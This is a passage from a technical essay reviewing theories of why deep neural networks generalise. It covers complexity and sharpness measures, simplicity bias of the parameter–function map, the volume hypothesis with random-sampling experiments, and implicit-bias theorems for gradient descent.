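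"In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization" (Dziugaite et al., 2020) compared 24 complexity measures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Each test involved two settings that differed in one respect, such as a depth of two layers or three. The study trained ten networks from different random seeds for each setting, and discarded tests in which the gap between training and test error differed between settings by no more than the noise. Across 1.6 million comparisons, every measure had at least one test in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change in the gap.

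Most measures predicted well how the generalisation gap changed with the size of the training set. Some norm measures, however, rose with more data in shallow, narrow networks, as Nagarajan and Kolter had found. The effect of depth was much harder to predict. One PAC-Bayes measure based on flatness did well when depth went from three layers to four but failed completely when it went from four to five. Width changed the gap so little that only 328 of 4,000 width tests passed the noise check.

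Judging a measure by one complete failure among so many tests is harsh, and Dziugaite and colleagues treat such a failure as a starting point for investigation. On SVHN alone, some measures were fairly reliable in 90% of the tests, which may be good enough for a rough predictor. But anyone who claims that low sharpness or a small norm causes good generalisation has to explain why the relationship reverses when the network gains a fifth layer.

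### Sharpness and a network with two weights

The sharpness of a trained network is how quickly its training loss rises as the weights move away from their final values. Some researchers measure the rise for random changes to the weights, and others for the change of a given size that raises the loss most. A third measure is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which gives the curvature in the direction where the loss curves upward most.

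Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in the 1990s that flat minima, where the loss stays low over a wide region of weights, generalise better. PAC-Bayes theory offers a reason, since weights that need little precision allow a broad posterior and so a smaller KL divergence from the prior. The idea regained popularity when Keskar and colleagues observed that training with large batches led to sharper minima and higher test error.

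Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that most definitions of flatness have a serious problem, because rescaling a ReLU network's weights can make a minimum as sharp as we like without changing the function.

A network with two weights shows this. Let f(x) = b × ReLU(ax), with a and b positive, and suppose the only training example is x = 1 with the correct output 1. The squared loss is (ab − 1)², which is zero whenever ab = 1. Multiplying a by ten and dividing b by ten leaves the output unchanged for every x, because ReLU(10ax) = 10 × ReLU(ax). At each of these minima, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian is 2(a² + b²).

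| a | b | Sharpness | Loss after adding 0.1 to b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.1 | about 200 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | about 20,000 | 100 |

All three rows describe the same function, so the true risk is the same in each. Sharpness in this sense therefore cannot determine how well a function generalises. It could still usefully predict test error for the networks people train in practice, because ordinary training does not rescale layers arbitrarily.

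### Relative sharpness and its record

One remedy is to change each weight in proportion to its size. Raising both a and b by 10% multiplies the output by 1.21, so the loss is about 0.044 in every row of the table. Several groups have proposed measures that rescaling does not affect, including the one in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). The best measure in Jiang and colleagues' comparison also accounts for the size of each weight.

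Zhang and Louis (2025), reviewing this work in *Position*, report that normalised versions of sharpness correlate with test error more reliably than the originals. They also note that sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for flat regions, typically improves accuracy. This is some evidence in favour of flatness, although the method changes the whole course of training and could help for another reason.

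Changes other than rescaling can also alter sharpness without much effect on test error. *Towards a better understanding of generalization measures in deep learning* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the choice of optimiser can produce very different values of common flatness measures.

### Small changes in training, large changes in the measure

Zhang and Louis tested many measures by making small changes to training that barely affected test error. One of these measures was the path norm, which multiplies the weights along each path from input to output and combines the results over all paths. The two-weight network has a single path, and its product ab equals 1 in every row of the table, so rescaling does not affect this measure.

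In one experiment, a ResNet-50, a standard image network, was trained on increasing amounts of FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. With SGD, the path norm began near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, the path norm was around 0.1 and had no steady trend. Cutting Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the path norm to between 100,000 and a million for small training sets, and it fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew. In another experiment with Adam, the path norm kept rising after the network had fitted every training example.

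A well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to the optimiser, but it gave nearly the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, which differ greatly in difficulty. The compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues had a similar weakness. Their complexity term hardly changed with the amount of data, and most of the bound came from the compressed network's errors on its training set.

Zhang and Louis agree that a good measure should respond to the choice of optimiser, because optimisers affect which function training returns. But they say it should not swing widely when predictions and test error stay essentially the same. Their path-norm experiments cannot fully settle whether path norm meets this requirement, because two networks with equal test error may still compute different functions. Their test is cleaner for networks whose normalisation layers cancel the overall size of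 the weights. They proved that, in these networks, a suitable schedule of growing learning rates can enormously increase the size of the weights while the network computes the same function at every step. Any measure that rises with the size of the weights then rises too, for no reason connected with generalisation.

A PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability that random weights fit the training data did best in their tests. It ranked the three datasets correctly and tracked the fall in error as data increased. But it does not depend on the trained weights, so it cannot explain why one optimiser does better than another. Louis also helped to develop this bound, so tests by other groups would be valuable.

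### One sample and function, two possible risks

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, by Gastpar and colleagues, shows that some of these failures are unavoidable. Its first impossibility result is that no bound can be tight for every algorithm and every distribution if it depends only on the training sample and the returned function. Margin and norm bounds depend only on these, so the result applies to them.

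Suppose inputs are strings of 40 binary digits, all equally likely, and a separate fair coin toss determines each string's correct label. The sample contains a million labelled strings. One algorithm happens to return the correct function whatever the sample is, so its true risk is zero. Another returns a function that fits the sample but labels every other string by a fresh coin toss, so its true risk is about 50%.

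In both cases, a person calculating the bound has a sample with random labels and a random-looking function that fits it. They cannot tell from the sample or the function which algorithm was used. A valid bound must therefore be about 50% in both cases, which is 50 points too high for the first algorithm. No complexity measure calculated from the same information could rank the two functions correctly either.

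The first algorithm is absurd because it is right only by luck. A bound that uses knowledge of the algorithm, such as a stability bound, could give different values in the two cases. Gastpar and colleagues' second result limits these bounds too, but not for an algorithm that always returns the same function. Hoeffding's inequality gives a tight bound for that algorithm on every data distribution, although the algorithm learns nothing.

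Neither result applies to estimating test error with fresh examples, because they provide information that training did not use. The results also allow a measure to work well on photographs with the usual optimisers, but its success would depend on facts about photographs and those optimisers.

### Average-case predictions

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, propose aiming for accurate predictions of what typically happens instead of worst-case guarantees. They call this programme learning mechanics, by analogy with mechanics in physics. Researchers may base a prediction on any well-tested assumption about the data, architecture and optimiser, and they test the prediction by experiment.

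Some of the most complete results are for linearised networks. A network's output is approximately a linear function of its weights while they stay close to their initial values, and in certain very wide networks the weights move so little that this approximation remains accurate throughout training. Theorists can then use the architecture and the structure of the inputs to calculate the expected test error for a given target function, rather than only an upper limit on it, and the results match experiments closely. But the internal features of these networks hardly change during training, whereas ordinary networks learn new ones, so the theory often overestimates how much data ordinary networks need.

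The best-known predictions for large models are empirical scaling laws. Within a family of architectures, test loss falls as a power law in model size, data and computation, and developers use these laws to decide how to divide a computing budget. Nobody can yet reliably predict the exponents from the data and architecture alone. Theory has been more useful for setting the learning rate. With conventional scaling, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider. Under the maximal update parameterisation it stays nearly constant, so developers can tune it on a small model and use the same value for a large one.

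Learning mechanics also explains part of the behaviour of sharpness. If the loss is quadratic with curvature h, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh, so the distance grows when h is greater than 2/η. In experiments that used the whole training set at each step, sharpness typically rose to about 2/η and then stayed close to it, a regime called the edge of stability.

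In the network with two weights, a learning rate of 0.02 gives a sharpness limit of 100. Gradient descent can settle at a = b = 1, where the sharpness is 4, but not at a = 10 and b = 0.1, where it is about 200. The learning rate thus affects the sharpness of the final weights even when the function is the same. This makes sharpness useful for describing training, but also helps explain why it is an unreliable predictor of test error. Simon and colleagues list as an open problem why a bias towards low curvature sometimes improves generalisation.

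The main drawback of this approach is that it gives no guarantee. Even if networks of some kind average 5% error, as predicted, one of them may have 20%, and the prediction may fail on data that violate its assumptions. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to fail in many small or specially constructed cases. They also aim mainly to predict coarse quantities such as total loss, and two networks with the same loss can disagree on many inputs. Another of their open problems is whether training generally favours the least complex functions among those with low loss, and by what measure of complexity.

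## The functions that random weights produce, and whether training samples from them

A network's parameter–function map takes each setting of the weights to the function it computes. Many settings compute the same function, and the number of settings varies greatly between functions, so random weights produce some functions with much higher probability than others. The probability P(f) that random weights compute a function f does not depend on the data, and these probabilities sum to one, so they form a prior over functions. If training amounted to drawing from this prior and keeping only functions that fit the data, the prior would determine how likely training is to return each of them.

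### Random weights in the seven-bit problem

Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis estimated the prior for the seven-bit network by drawing its weights at random up to 10 billion times and counting how often each function appeared. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, they report that the r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7 × r). On this curve, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%, while a uniform choice among the 2^128 functions would give it about 3 × 10^(−39). The full curve spans 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws cover only about the top ten of them, and the rest is extrapolation. Changing the distribution of the random weights made little difference.

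To measure complexity, they wrote each function as a string of 128 answers, with the inputs in numerical order, and applied Lempel and Ziv's method, which is related to file compression. The method reads the string from one end and cuts it into pieces, each the shortest stretch that has not occurred earlier, so a repetitive string produces few pieces. The Lempel–Ziv complexity is the number of pieces, averaged over a forward and a backward reading, multiplied by 7 (the base-2 logarithm of 128). Constant functions get the minimum value of 7.

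Every function that appeared often under random weights had low complexity, and the probability of the most likely function at each level of complexity fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose. Simplicity bias was therefore present before any training. A function's probability also fell as the length of a short logical formula for it increased, and as measures of how often its answer changes when an input digit flips increased.

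These measures usually agree but can differ on particular functions. For example, the parity function is true when its input has an odd number of 1s. A very short program computes it, but flipping any digit changes the answer, so it scores as highly complex on the measures based on flipping digits. Valle-Pérez and colleagues leave open which measure best captures the regularities of real data.

They also drew random weights for a four-layer convolutional network and used it to label 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Again, the more probable labellings were less complex. There were too many possible labellings to estimate these probabilities by counting repeats, so they calculated them with a Gaussian process, which describes the outputs of an infinitely wide network with random weights.

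### The coding-theorem argument

A result from algorithmic information theory offers a reason to expect this pattern. Suppose a program contains a description of the network and of the distribution from which its weights come. The program can calculate P(f) for every function and, since any prior gives a code, assign each function a codeword of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. The program and the codeword together specify f. If c is the program's length, then up to rounding

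K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + c, and therefore P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c)

Here K(f) is the function's Kolmogorov complexity. A function whose complexity is far above c must be improbable. Valle-Pérez and colleagues used a practical version from earlier work by Dingle, Camargo and Louis. It replaces K with a computable measure and uses two fitted constants to set the slope and height of the limit.

The argument gives only an upper limit on each function's probability, so a map that made all 2^128 functions equally likely would also satisfy it. Valle-Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the argument does not prove a map is biased, only that any bias must take this form. A related result shows that randomly drawn outputs usually lie close to the limit, but an individual simple function can still be very rare.

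The constant c also matters. In the seven-bit problem, a list of 128 answers specifies any function, and a program that simulates a network and computes these probabilities is probably longer than that list. If so, the inequality allows every function a probability as high as 1. For inputs of 20 binary digits, a full list has about a million answers, so the same program would be much shorter than the list. The simplicity bias of the small network is therefore an experimental finding that the theorem made plausible but did not strictly predict.

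Replacing K with a computable measure adds another assumption. The digits of π have high Lempel–Ziv complexity, though a short program prints them. The practical version therefore assumes that the map does not mostly produce such outputs. Valle-Pérez and colleagues call this perhaps the least understood of their conditions. Their main support for it is that they found no function with both high probability and high Lempel–Ziv complexity.

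### Weakening the bias

In ReLU networks, the simplicity bias barely changes with the spread of the random weights, so it is hard to show that the bias, rather than some other property of the network, produces good generalisation. Mingard and colleagues therefore used tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. As the spread increases, a tanh network enters a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer and similar inputs get unrelated outputs.

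They used ten layers of 40 units and set the spread of the weights, σ_w, to values from 1 to 8. At σ_w = 1, the prior resembled that of a ReLU network. At σ_w = 8, it still favoured simple functions, and they estimated that the simplest were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. Even so, after training on 64 of the 128 inputs, the chaotic network (σ_w = 8) made many more mistakes than the network with σ_w = 1 when the target was simple. It usually returned a function more complex than the target, whereas the network with σ_w = 1 usually returned a simpler one. Both did badly on very complex targets.

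A bias of 10^25 can be too weak because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability near 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and random weights are about as likely to produce a function of complexity 20 as one of complexity 100. Mingard and colleagues found an almost flat distribution over complexity at a spread of 1. If the bias is slightly weaker, complex functions dominate. For example, if the probability falls as 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 120 have, in total, about 1,000 times the probability of functions of complexity 20.

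This is better evidence than a correlation, because Mingard and colleagues changed the prior and generalisation changed with it. But the spread of the starting weights also affects how gradient descent moves, so the prior may not account for the whole difference. To test their explanation, the researchers predicted the complexity of the trained functions without using training results. For each level of complexity, they multiplied its prior probability by the chance that the most accurate functions at that level would fit a random training sample. The predictions matched the main features of the trained networks' results for both spreads, three targets and several sample sizes.

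On MNIST and CIFAR-10, test error also rose with the spread of the weights and depth, both of which push a tanh network further into the chaotic regime. Those networks were too large to make the same prediction for, so the only evidence from them is that the pattern looks similar.

### A bound from the probability of the labels

The prior also gives a PAC-Bayes bound. Let P(S) be the marginal likelihood, here the probability that a single random draw of the weights labels every example in the sample S correctly. Let the posterior Q* be the prior restricted to the functions that fit, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one. For each of these functions Q*(f)/P(f) = 1/P(S), so the KL divergence of Q* from the prior is exactly ln(1/P(S)). If some function in the class always gives the correct labels, then with probability at least 1 − δ over samples of n examples,

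−ln(1 − R(Q*)) ≤ (ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1)

R(Q*) is the average true risk of functions drawn from Q*. Here 1/P(S) takes the place of the number of functions in the finite-class bound. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) gives the intuition that random-weight sampling, also called guess and check, needs about 1/P(S) draws on average to find a network that fits, so in effect it searches a class of about that many functions.

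Take 64 examples with two possible labels and δ = 5%. The term ln(2n/δ) is then 7.8.

| Probability of the labels, P(S) | ln(1/P(S)) | Right-hand side | Limit on average true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(−20) | 13.9 | 0.345 | 29% |
| 2^(−64) | 44.4 | 0.829 | 56% |

The first limit is informative, but the second is vacuous because random guessing has an error rate of 50%. Sixty-four different inputs have 2^64 possible labellings, whose probabilities sum to one, so the average labelling has probability 2^(−64). The bound is useful only when random weights produce the true labelling much more often than they produce an average labelling.

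The correct function fits every sample, so P(S) is at least that function's prior probability. In the seven-bit problem, a probability of 2^(−20) belongs to roughly the 12,000th most common function on the fitted curve. Suppose the target is such a function, with complexity 20. There are about 2^100 functions of complexity 100, and about 2^36 of them match 64 given labels by chance. Each has a probability near 2^(−100), so together they have a probability of about 2^(−64), far below the target's 2^(−20). Sampling from the posterior will therefore hardly ever return one. It is much more likely to return a function close to the target, such as the target with one hidden answer changed, which takes only a few more bits to describe.

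Valle-Pérez and colleagues calculated the bound for networks trained on 10,000 images, with the ten classes merged into two. For a convolutional network, the test error was 2.3% on MNIST and the bound was 13.4%. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 32.0% and 48.5%. When they randomised more of the labels, the test error and the bound both rose.

These figures are estimates, and they don't guarantee anything about a network trained by SGD, because the bound covers functions drawn from Q*. P(S) is far too small to measure for 10,000 images, so the researchers estimated it using the Gaussian process for infinitely wide networks and a further approximation, which they say appears to overestimate probabilities. An overestimate of P(S) makes the bound too low.

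### Comparing trained functions with the prior

To apply the bound to ordinary training, Valle-Pérez and colleagues assumed that SGD samples almost uniformly from the weights that fit the data. They tested this by training the seven-bit network many times on 118 of the 128 inputs, which left ten inputs held out and 1,024 possible functions that fit the training labels. They compared how often training produced each function with that function's probability under the prior, given the same labels. The two were close, with some scatter.

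The test used two variants of SGD, because the ordinary version often failed to fit every label. The agreement was much worse when the weights were assumed to have a smaller spread. In networks trained on images, the weights had a spread about ten times smaller than the assumed one, and using the measured spread raised the bound above 50%. Valle-Pérez and colleagues suggest this may be a sign that SGD finds better solutions than the prior alone would predict.

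Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis made a wider comparison in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021). Across many datasets and architectures, they found that the probability of SGD reaching a function was, to a first approximation, the function's probability under the prior given the data. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the calculation assumes infinitely wide networks and so does not apply to practical ones. The earlier work gives some reason to trust the infinite-width approximation at finite width, though the test was very small. For ten MNIST images, the probabilities of the different labellings under a random network of moderate width were very close to those under the Gaussian process.

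Mingard and colleagues claim to explain why large networks generalise at all, when most functions that fit the data do not. They do not claim to explain why, among networks that generalise, some do so better than others, and they accept that the optimiser can add useful biases of its own.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think that real training probably does not sample exactly from the posterior. A noisy form of gradient descent does so in theory, but only after an unrealistically long run. Ordinary optimisers also do not sample in proportion to the prior within a loss valley that curves more in some directions than in others. Scherlis and Belrose therefore defend a weaker claim, that training reaches each low-loss region with a probability proportional to the total prior probability of the basin around it.

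### Guess and check

In 2022, Chiang and colleagues tested the idea more directly. They drew random weights until a network fitted the training data, then compared its test accuracy with that of networks trained by gradient descent. The accuracies were similar when the networks had the same normalised loss, which adjusts the loss for the size of the weights. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis: among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy a much larger volume than those that generalise badly. On this view, most of the inductive bias comes from the architecture, and the implicit bias of gradient descent is secondary.

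Peleg and Hein found a problem with the starting weights used by Chiang and colleagues, who drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. This range makes a network's outputs large, so once the network labels every training example correctly, its loss is tiny and its gradients almost vanish. Training then stops making progress while some examples are still close to the decision boundary. Researchers usually scale the starting weights to the size of each layer. In the ReLU networks of this experiment, rescaling a whole layer changes no label, so the choice of scale does not affect the accuracy of random sampling.

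Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 small convolutional networks trained by SGD and 2,000 found by random sampling, all of which fitted 16 MNIST images of zeros and sevens. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues used, the average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for random sampling. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. They also stopped SGD with standard starting weights after one pass through the data, so that its normalised losses were comparable to those of the sampled networks. The SGD networks still had better test accuracy than sampled networks with equal loss.

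These results give each side some support. The sampled networks got almost 83% right after 16 examples, against 50% for guessing, so the architecture supplies a useful bias even without gradients. But they made more than four times as many mistakes as the well-trained networks. If good generalisation means 96% accuracy, the networks that achieve it occupy only a small part of the volume, yet SGD finds them.

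### Width and depth

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that the answer can depend on the shape of the network. They studied matrix factorisation, in which a learner reconstructs a table of numbers from a limited set of measurements, representing it as a product of weight matrices. The true table has low rank, meaning that a few rows determine all the others.

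For example, suppose a learner knows three entries of a two-by-two table: the top row is 1, 2 and the bottom row begins with 3. If the table has rank one, the bottom row is a multiple of the top row, so the missing entry must be 6. In a wide random product of two matrices, each entry is a sum of many independent terms, and the entries behave almost like independent random numbers. Among random products that match the three known entries, the missing entry is therefore scattered around zero. But a product of many random matrices usually has a rank close to one, so the missing entry tends to be close to 6.

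Alexander and colleagues prove that random sampling deteriorates as width grows, until it is no better than a single draw that ignores the data. This holds for linear networks and for several non-linear operations, including tanh. They also prove that in linear networks, with the overall size of the product held constant, random sampling improves as depth grows until it is perfect. Gradient descent generalised well in all their experiments. To their knowledge, the width result is the first proof that random sampling can be worse than gradient descent.

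Experiments on other systems gave different results. Zhang (2022, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*) estimated volumes for a small network that separates two-dimensional points arranged in spirals. The table shows how the volume-weighted test accuracy of networks that fit the data changes with width and depth.

| Study | System | Greater width | Greater depth |
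|---|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein | Image networks, two classes, up to 32 examples | Little change | Worse |
| Alexander and colleagues | Matrix factorisation | Worse | Better |
| Zhang | Spiral points | Not compared | Better |
| Pakman and colleagues | Image networks with binary weights, ten classes | Usually slightly better | Mixed |

SGD improved with width in Peleg and Hein's experiments, so they attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser. Depth affected SGD and random sampling in much the same way, so they attribute its effect to the architecture. They do not claim that greater depth is always harmful, and the table does not support a general rule about width or depth.

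### Larger datasets and a high-entropy advantage

Yang, Zhang, Shang and Zhang reported results in 2026 that favour the volume hypothesis. They estimated how much of the weight space has a given training loss and test performance, using methods from molecular dynamics, which physicists developed to simulate moving atoms. According to Pakman and colleagues, at low training loss the volume was often greatest where test performance was at least as good as that of well-tuned SGD. Yang and colleagues call this the high-entropy advantage, where entropy means the logarithm of volume. In one of their examples, the advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough.

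A follow-up, *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), shows that networks with similar test accuracy can have weights that differ in ways the accuracy does not reveal. It compares sampled networks with networks trained by AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser with weight decay, on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. After both kinds had learned the task, they had to memorise new data with random noise. The sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the trained ones fell to about 75%.

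### Counting networks with binary weights

Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples, while Yang and colleagues used much larger datasets. Pakman and colleagues thought this difference might explain the conflicting results, so they tested sizes in between. They could not use ordinary random sampling because, with ten classes and 600 examples, a network that guesses each label at random fits them all with a probability of 10^(−600).

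The study restricted every weight to +1 or −1, so the number of possible networks is finite. The base model has one convolutional layer, a layer of 64 ReLU units and ten outputs. It has 75,958 weights, so there are 2^75,958 possible settings. The goal was to find g(A, Q), the number of weight settings that classify A training images and Q test images correctly. Physicists call such a count a density of states.

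The Wang–Landau algorithm estimates these counts with a random walk. It starts with the same estimate of g for every pair (A, Q) and repeats these steps:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights (usually three to nine here) and calculate the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
2. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or with certainty if this ratio is above one.
3. Multiply the estimate for the current pair by a factor f, which begins at about 2.718.

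Every visit raises the estimate for that pair by a factor of f and makes the walk less likely to return. Without this correction, a pair with a million times as many networks would get a million times as many visits, so equal visits mean that the estimates have become proportional to the true counts. Once the walk has visited all the pairs about equally often, the algorithm replaces f with its square root and starts counting visits again. It repeats this until f is almost exactly one.

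Pakman and colleagues ran four or six walks at once over overlapping ranges of accuracy, with occasional swaps between the walks. They considered only networks with at most five training errors and with test accuracy in a window about ten percentage points wide around the peak in the counts. Among networks that fit every training image, the counts fell so steeply away from the peak that random sampling would almost always land near it. They therefore took the test accuracy at the peak as the result of random sampling.

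The table gives the base model's test accuracy in per cent. Gradient descent used the whole training set at every step. Both gradient descent and SGD used a training method adapted to binary weights.

| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
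| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

On MNIST, the advantage of gradient descent over random sampling fell from 30.2 percentage points to 13.5. It also fell between 30 and 600 images for a deeper and a wider model, and on Fashion-MNIST, though not always steadily. For the deeper model on MNIST, it rose from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600. Full-batch gradient descent did better than SGD in every comparison, so the noise from small batches cannot explain gradient training's advantage here.

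Pakman and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to the size of the training set. When it is small, many kinds of function fit it, and most of them generalise badly. Gradient training reaches unusually good ones, as Peleg and Hein observed. As the training set grows, the networks that fit it concentrate in a narrower range of test accuracies, and a typical one comes closer to the accuracy of a trained network, as in the results of Yang and colleagues. The measured peaks in the distribution of test accuracy narrowed with more data in every case.

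This is a reasonable account, but measuring the gap in percentage points exaggerates the support for it, because the gap has to shrink as both accuracies approach 100%. If we compare numbers of mistakes instead, the advantage of full-batch gradient descent grew with more images on MNIST but shrank on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, sampled networks of the base model made 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, this ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The ratios for the other two models also rose on MNIST and fell on Fashion-MNIST.

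These results also do not show what happens with the full 60,000 images. The slowest run, with 600 images and about 152,000 weights, took almost a billion steps per walk and 645 hours. Pakman and colleagues say they aim to isolate a geometric effect, not to model large-scale training, and that binary weights differ from the continuous weights most networks use. The studies they try to reconcile also differ in architecture, task and number of classes, any of which could contribute to the disagreement.

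Direct sampling is hopeless for language models. Scherlis and Belrose took the trained weights of Pythia 31M, a small language model, and the region around them where the predictions are almost the same. They estimated the probability that random initial weights would land in that region at one in 10^360,000,000. This corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, more than it takes to store 31 million 32-bit weights uncompressed. Their method can greatly underestimate the volume of such regions. They also found that networks which overfit occupied smaller regions than networks which generalised well, as the volume hypothesis predicts. This does not show that the probability of training ending in a region is proportional to the region's size.

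### Volume as an explanation

Pakman and colleagues argue that the volume of good solutions is not a basic explanation, even where the hypothesis holds. Whether a function generalises well depends on the correct labels outside the sample, so the training set and the architecture alone do not determine which solutions are good. In the seven-bit problem with 64 revealed labels, the prior gives each function that fits those labels a definite volume, whatever the hidden labels are. If "always true" fits and has a large volume, it generalises perfectly when the hidden labels are all true, but gets every hidden input wrong when they are all false. Saying that good solutions have a large volume therefore comes close to saying that random sampling works on that problem.

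They consider simplicity bias more fundamental because it is a property of the distribution over functions that the architecture and random weights produce. On this view, good solutions have a large volume when the correct function is among the simple ones that random weights often produce. I think this is right, although "simple" still has to be defined by some measure, and the parity example shows that the choice of measure can matter. The prior P(f) can be defined without a measure of simplicity. It would explain good generalisation on a particular task if it gave high probability to functions close to the correct one and if training followed it closely enough.

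## What gradient descent is proved to converge to

For some simple models, theorems identify the function that training produces, so there is no need to estimate it by sampling weights or repeating runs. Most of these theorems describe the limit as training time goes to infinity. This limit depends on the loss, the starting weights, the optimiser and how the weights combine to form the function.

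### The solution closest to the starting point

A linear model with weights w predicts the number w·x = w1x1 + w2x2 + … for an input x. If it has more weights than training examples, infinitely many weight settings usually fit the data exactly. For example, suppose the model has two weights and one training example, with input (1, 2) and correct output 5. Every setting with w1 + 2w2 = 5 fits.

The gradient of the squared loss (w·x − 5)² is 2(w·x − 5) times the input (1, 2), so every step of gradient descent moves the weights along that direction. Training from (0, 0) reaches the line of solutions at (1, 2). From (3, 0), the prediction starts at 3, and moving the weights by t × (1, 2) raises it by 5t. The prediction reaches 5 at t = 0.4, so training ends at (3.4, 0.8).

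For the new input (1, 0), one of these functions predicts 1 and the other 3.4. For (2, −1), which is at right angles to the training input, they predict 0 and 6, as they did before training. Gradient descent does not change a linear model's weights in directions at right angles to all the training inputs.

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, give the general argument. Let w0 be the starting weights and w the solution that training reaches. Every gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so w − w0 is one too. Any other solution w′ makes the same predictions on the training inputs, so w′ − w is at right angles to all of them, and therefore to w − w0. By Pythagoras' theorem,

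‖w′ − w0‖² = ‖w − w0‖² + ‖w′ − w‖²

So w is closer to w0 than any other solution is. Starting from zero, gradient descent reaches the interpolating solution with the smallest norm, which in the example is (1, 2).

The proof assumes that training converges to zero loss, but the step size and batch size used to get there don't affect the limit. When training starts from zero, the usual kinds of momentum (which carry part of each step over into the next) don't change the limit either.

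### Maximum margin

The limit is different in classification. With labels y of +1 or −1, the logistic loss on an example is ln(1 + e^(−y w·x)), which is never zero. If the data are linearly separable, meaning that some weight vector w gives every training example the correct sign, the loss approaches zero only as the length of w grows without bound. The predicted labels depend only on the direction of w.

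Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to the one with the largest margin. As the weights grow, each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially with its margin. The examples with the smallest margins soon supply nearly all of the gradient, so training keeps turning the weights towards them. After t steps the weights are

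w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest vector with y w·x ≥ 1 on every example, and ρ(t) grows far more slowly than ln t. The theorem holds for any starting point and any sufficiently small learning rate.

The starting point can nevertheless affect the labels for longer than anyone could train. Suppose the only training input is (1, 2), with label +1, and the model is trained with the simpler loss e^(−w·x) and a learning rate of 0.1. If the weights start at (0, 0), they always point along (1, 2), so the model gives the new input (3, −2) a negative label. If they start at (3, 0), the model gives that input a positive label. After a million steps from (3, 0), the loss is about 0.000002 and the weights are about (5.0, 4.0), but the label is still positive. It becomes negative only after about 1.4 × 10^21 steps.

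The 2022 review *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* combines this theorem with margin bounds to explain generalisation when there are more weights than examples. Gradient descent converges to the direction, among the many that fit the data, for which the bounds give the strongest guarantee. The explanation holds only if the data allow a large margin relative to the number of examples and training runs long enough to come close to that margin.

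### Networks whose outputs scale with their weights

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the result to some non-linear networks. A network is homogeneous if, for some fixed L, multiplying all its weights by any positive number c multiplies its output by c^L. ReLU networks without offsets have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. Dividing the smallest margin in the training set by ‖θ‖^L, where θ is the list of all weights, gives a normalised margin that rescaling the weights does not change.

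Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly, a slightly smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. Any direction the weights converge to satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for minimising ‖θ‖ while keeping every margin at least 1. For ReLU networks, Lyu and Li proved this only for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Their result for ordinary steps requires a smooth network.

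The weights with the largest margin must satisfy the KKT conditions, but other weights can satisfy them too. Take two training inputs of length 1 at an angle of 100° to each other, both labelled +1, and a network with two hidden ReLU units. One unit pointing midway between the inputs can give both a margin of 1, with squared weights that sum to about 3.1. The two units can also each point at a different input and be inactive on the other, which gives the same margins but with squared weights that sum to 4. This second arrangement satisfies the KKT conditions but has a smaller normalised margin. If training starts with each unit active on only its own input, gradient flow moves each unit only towards that input and keeps it inactive on the other, so training never leaves this arrangement.

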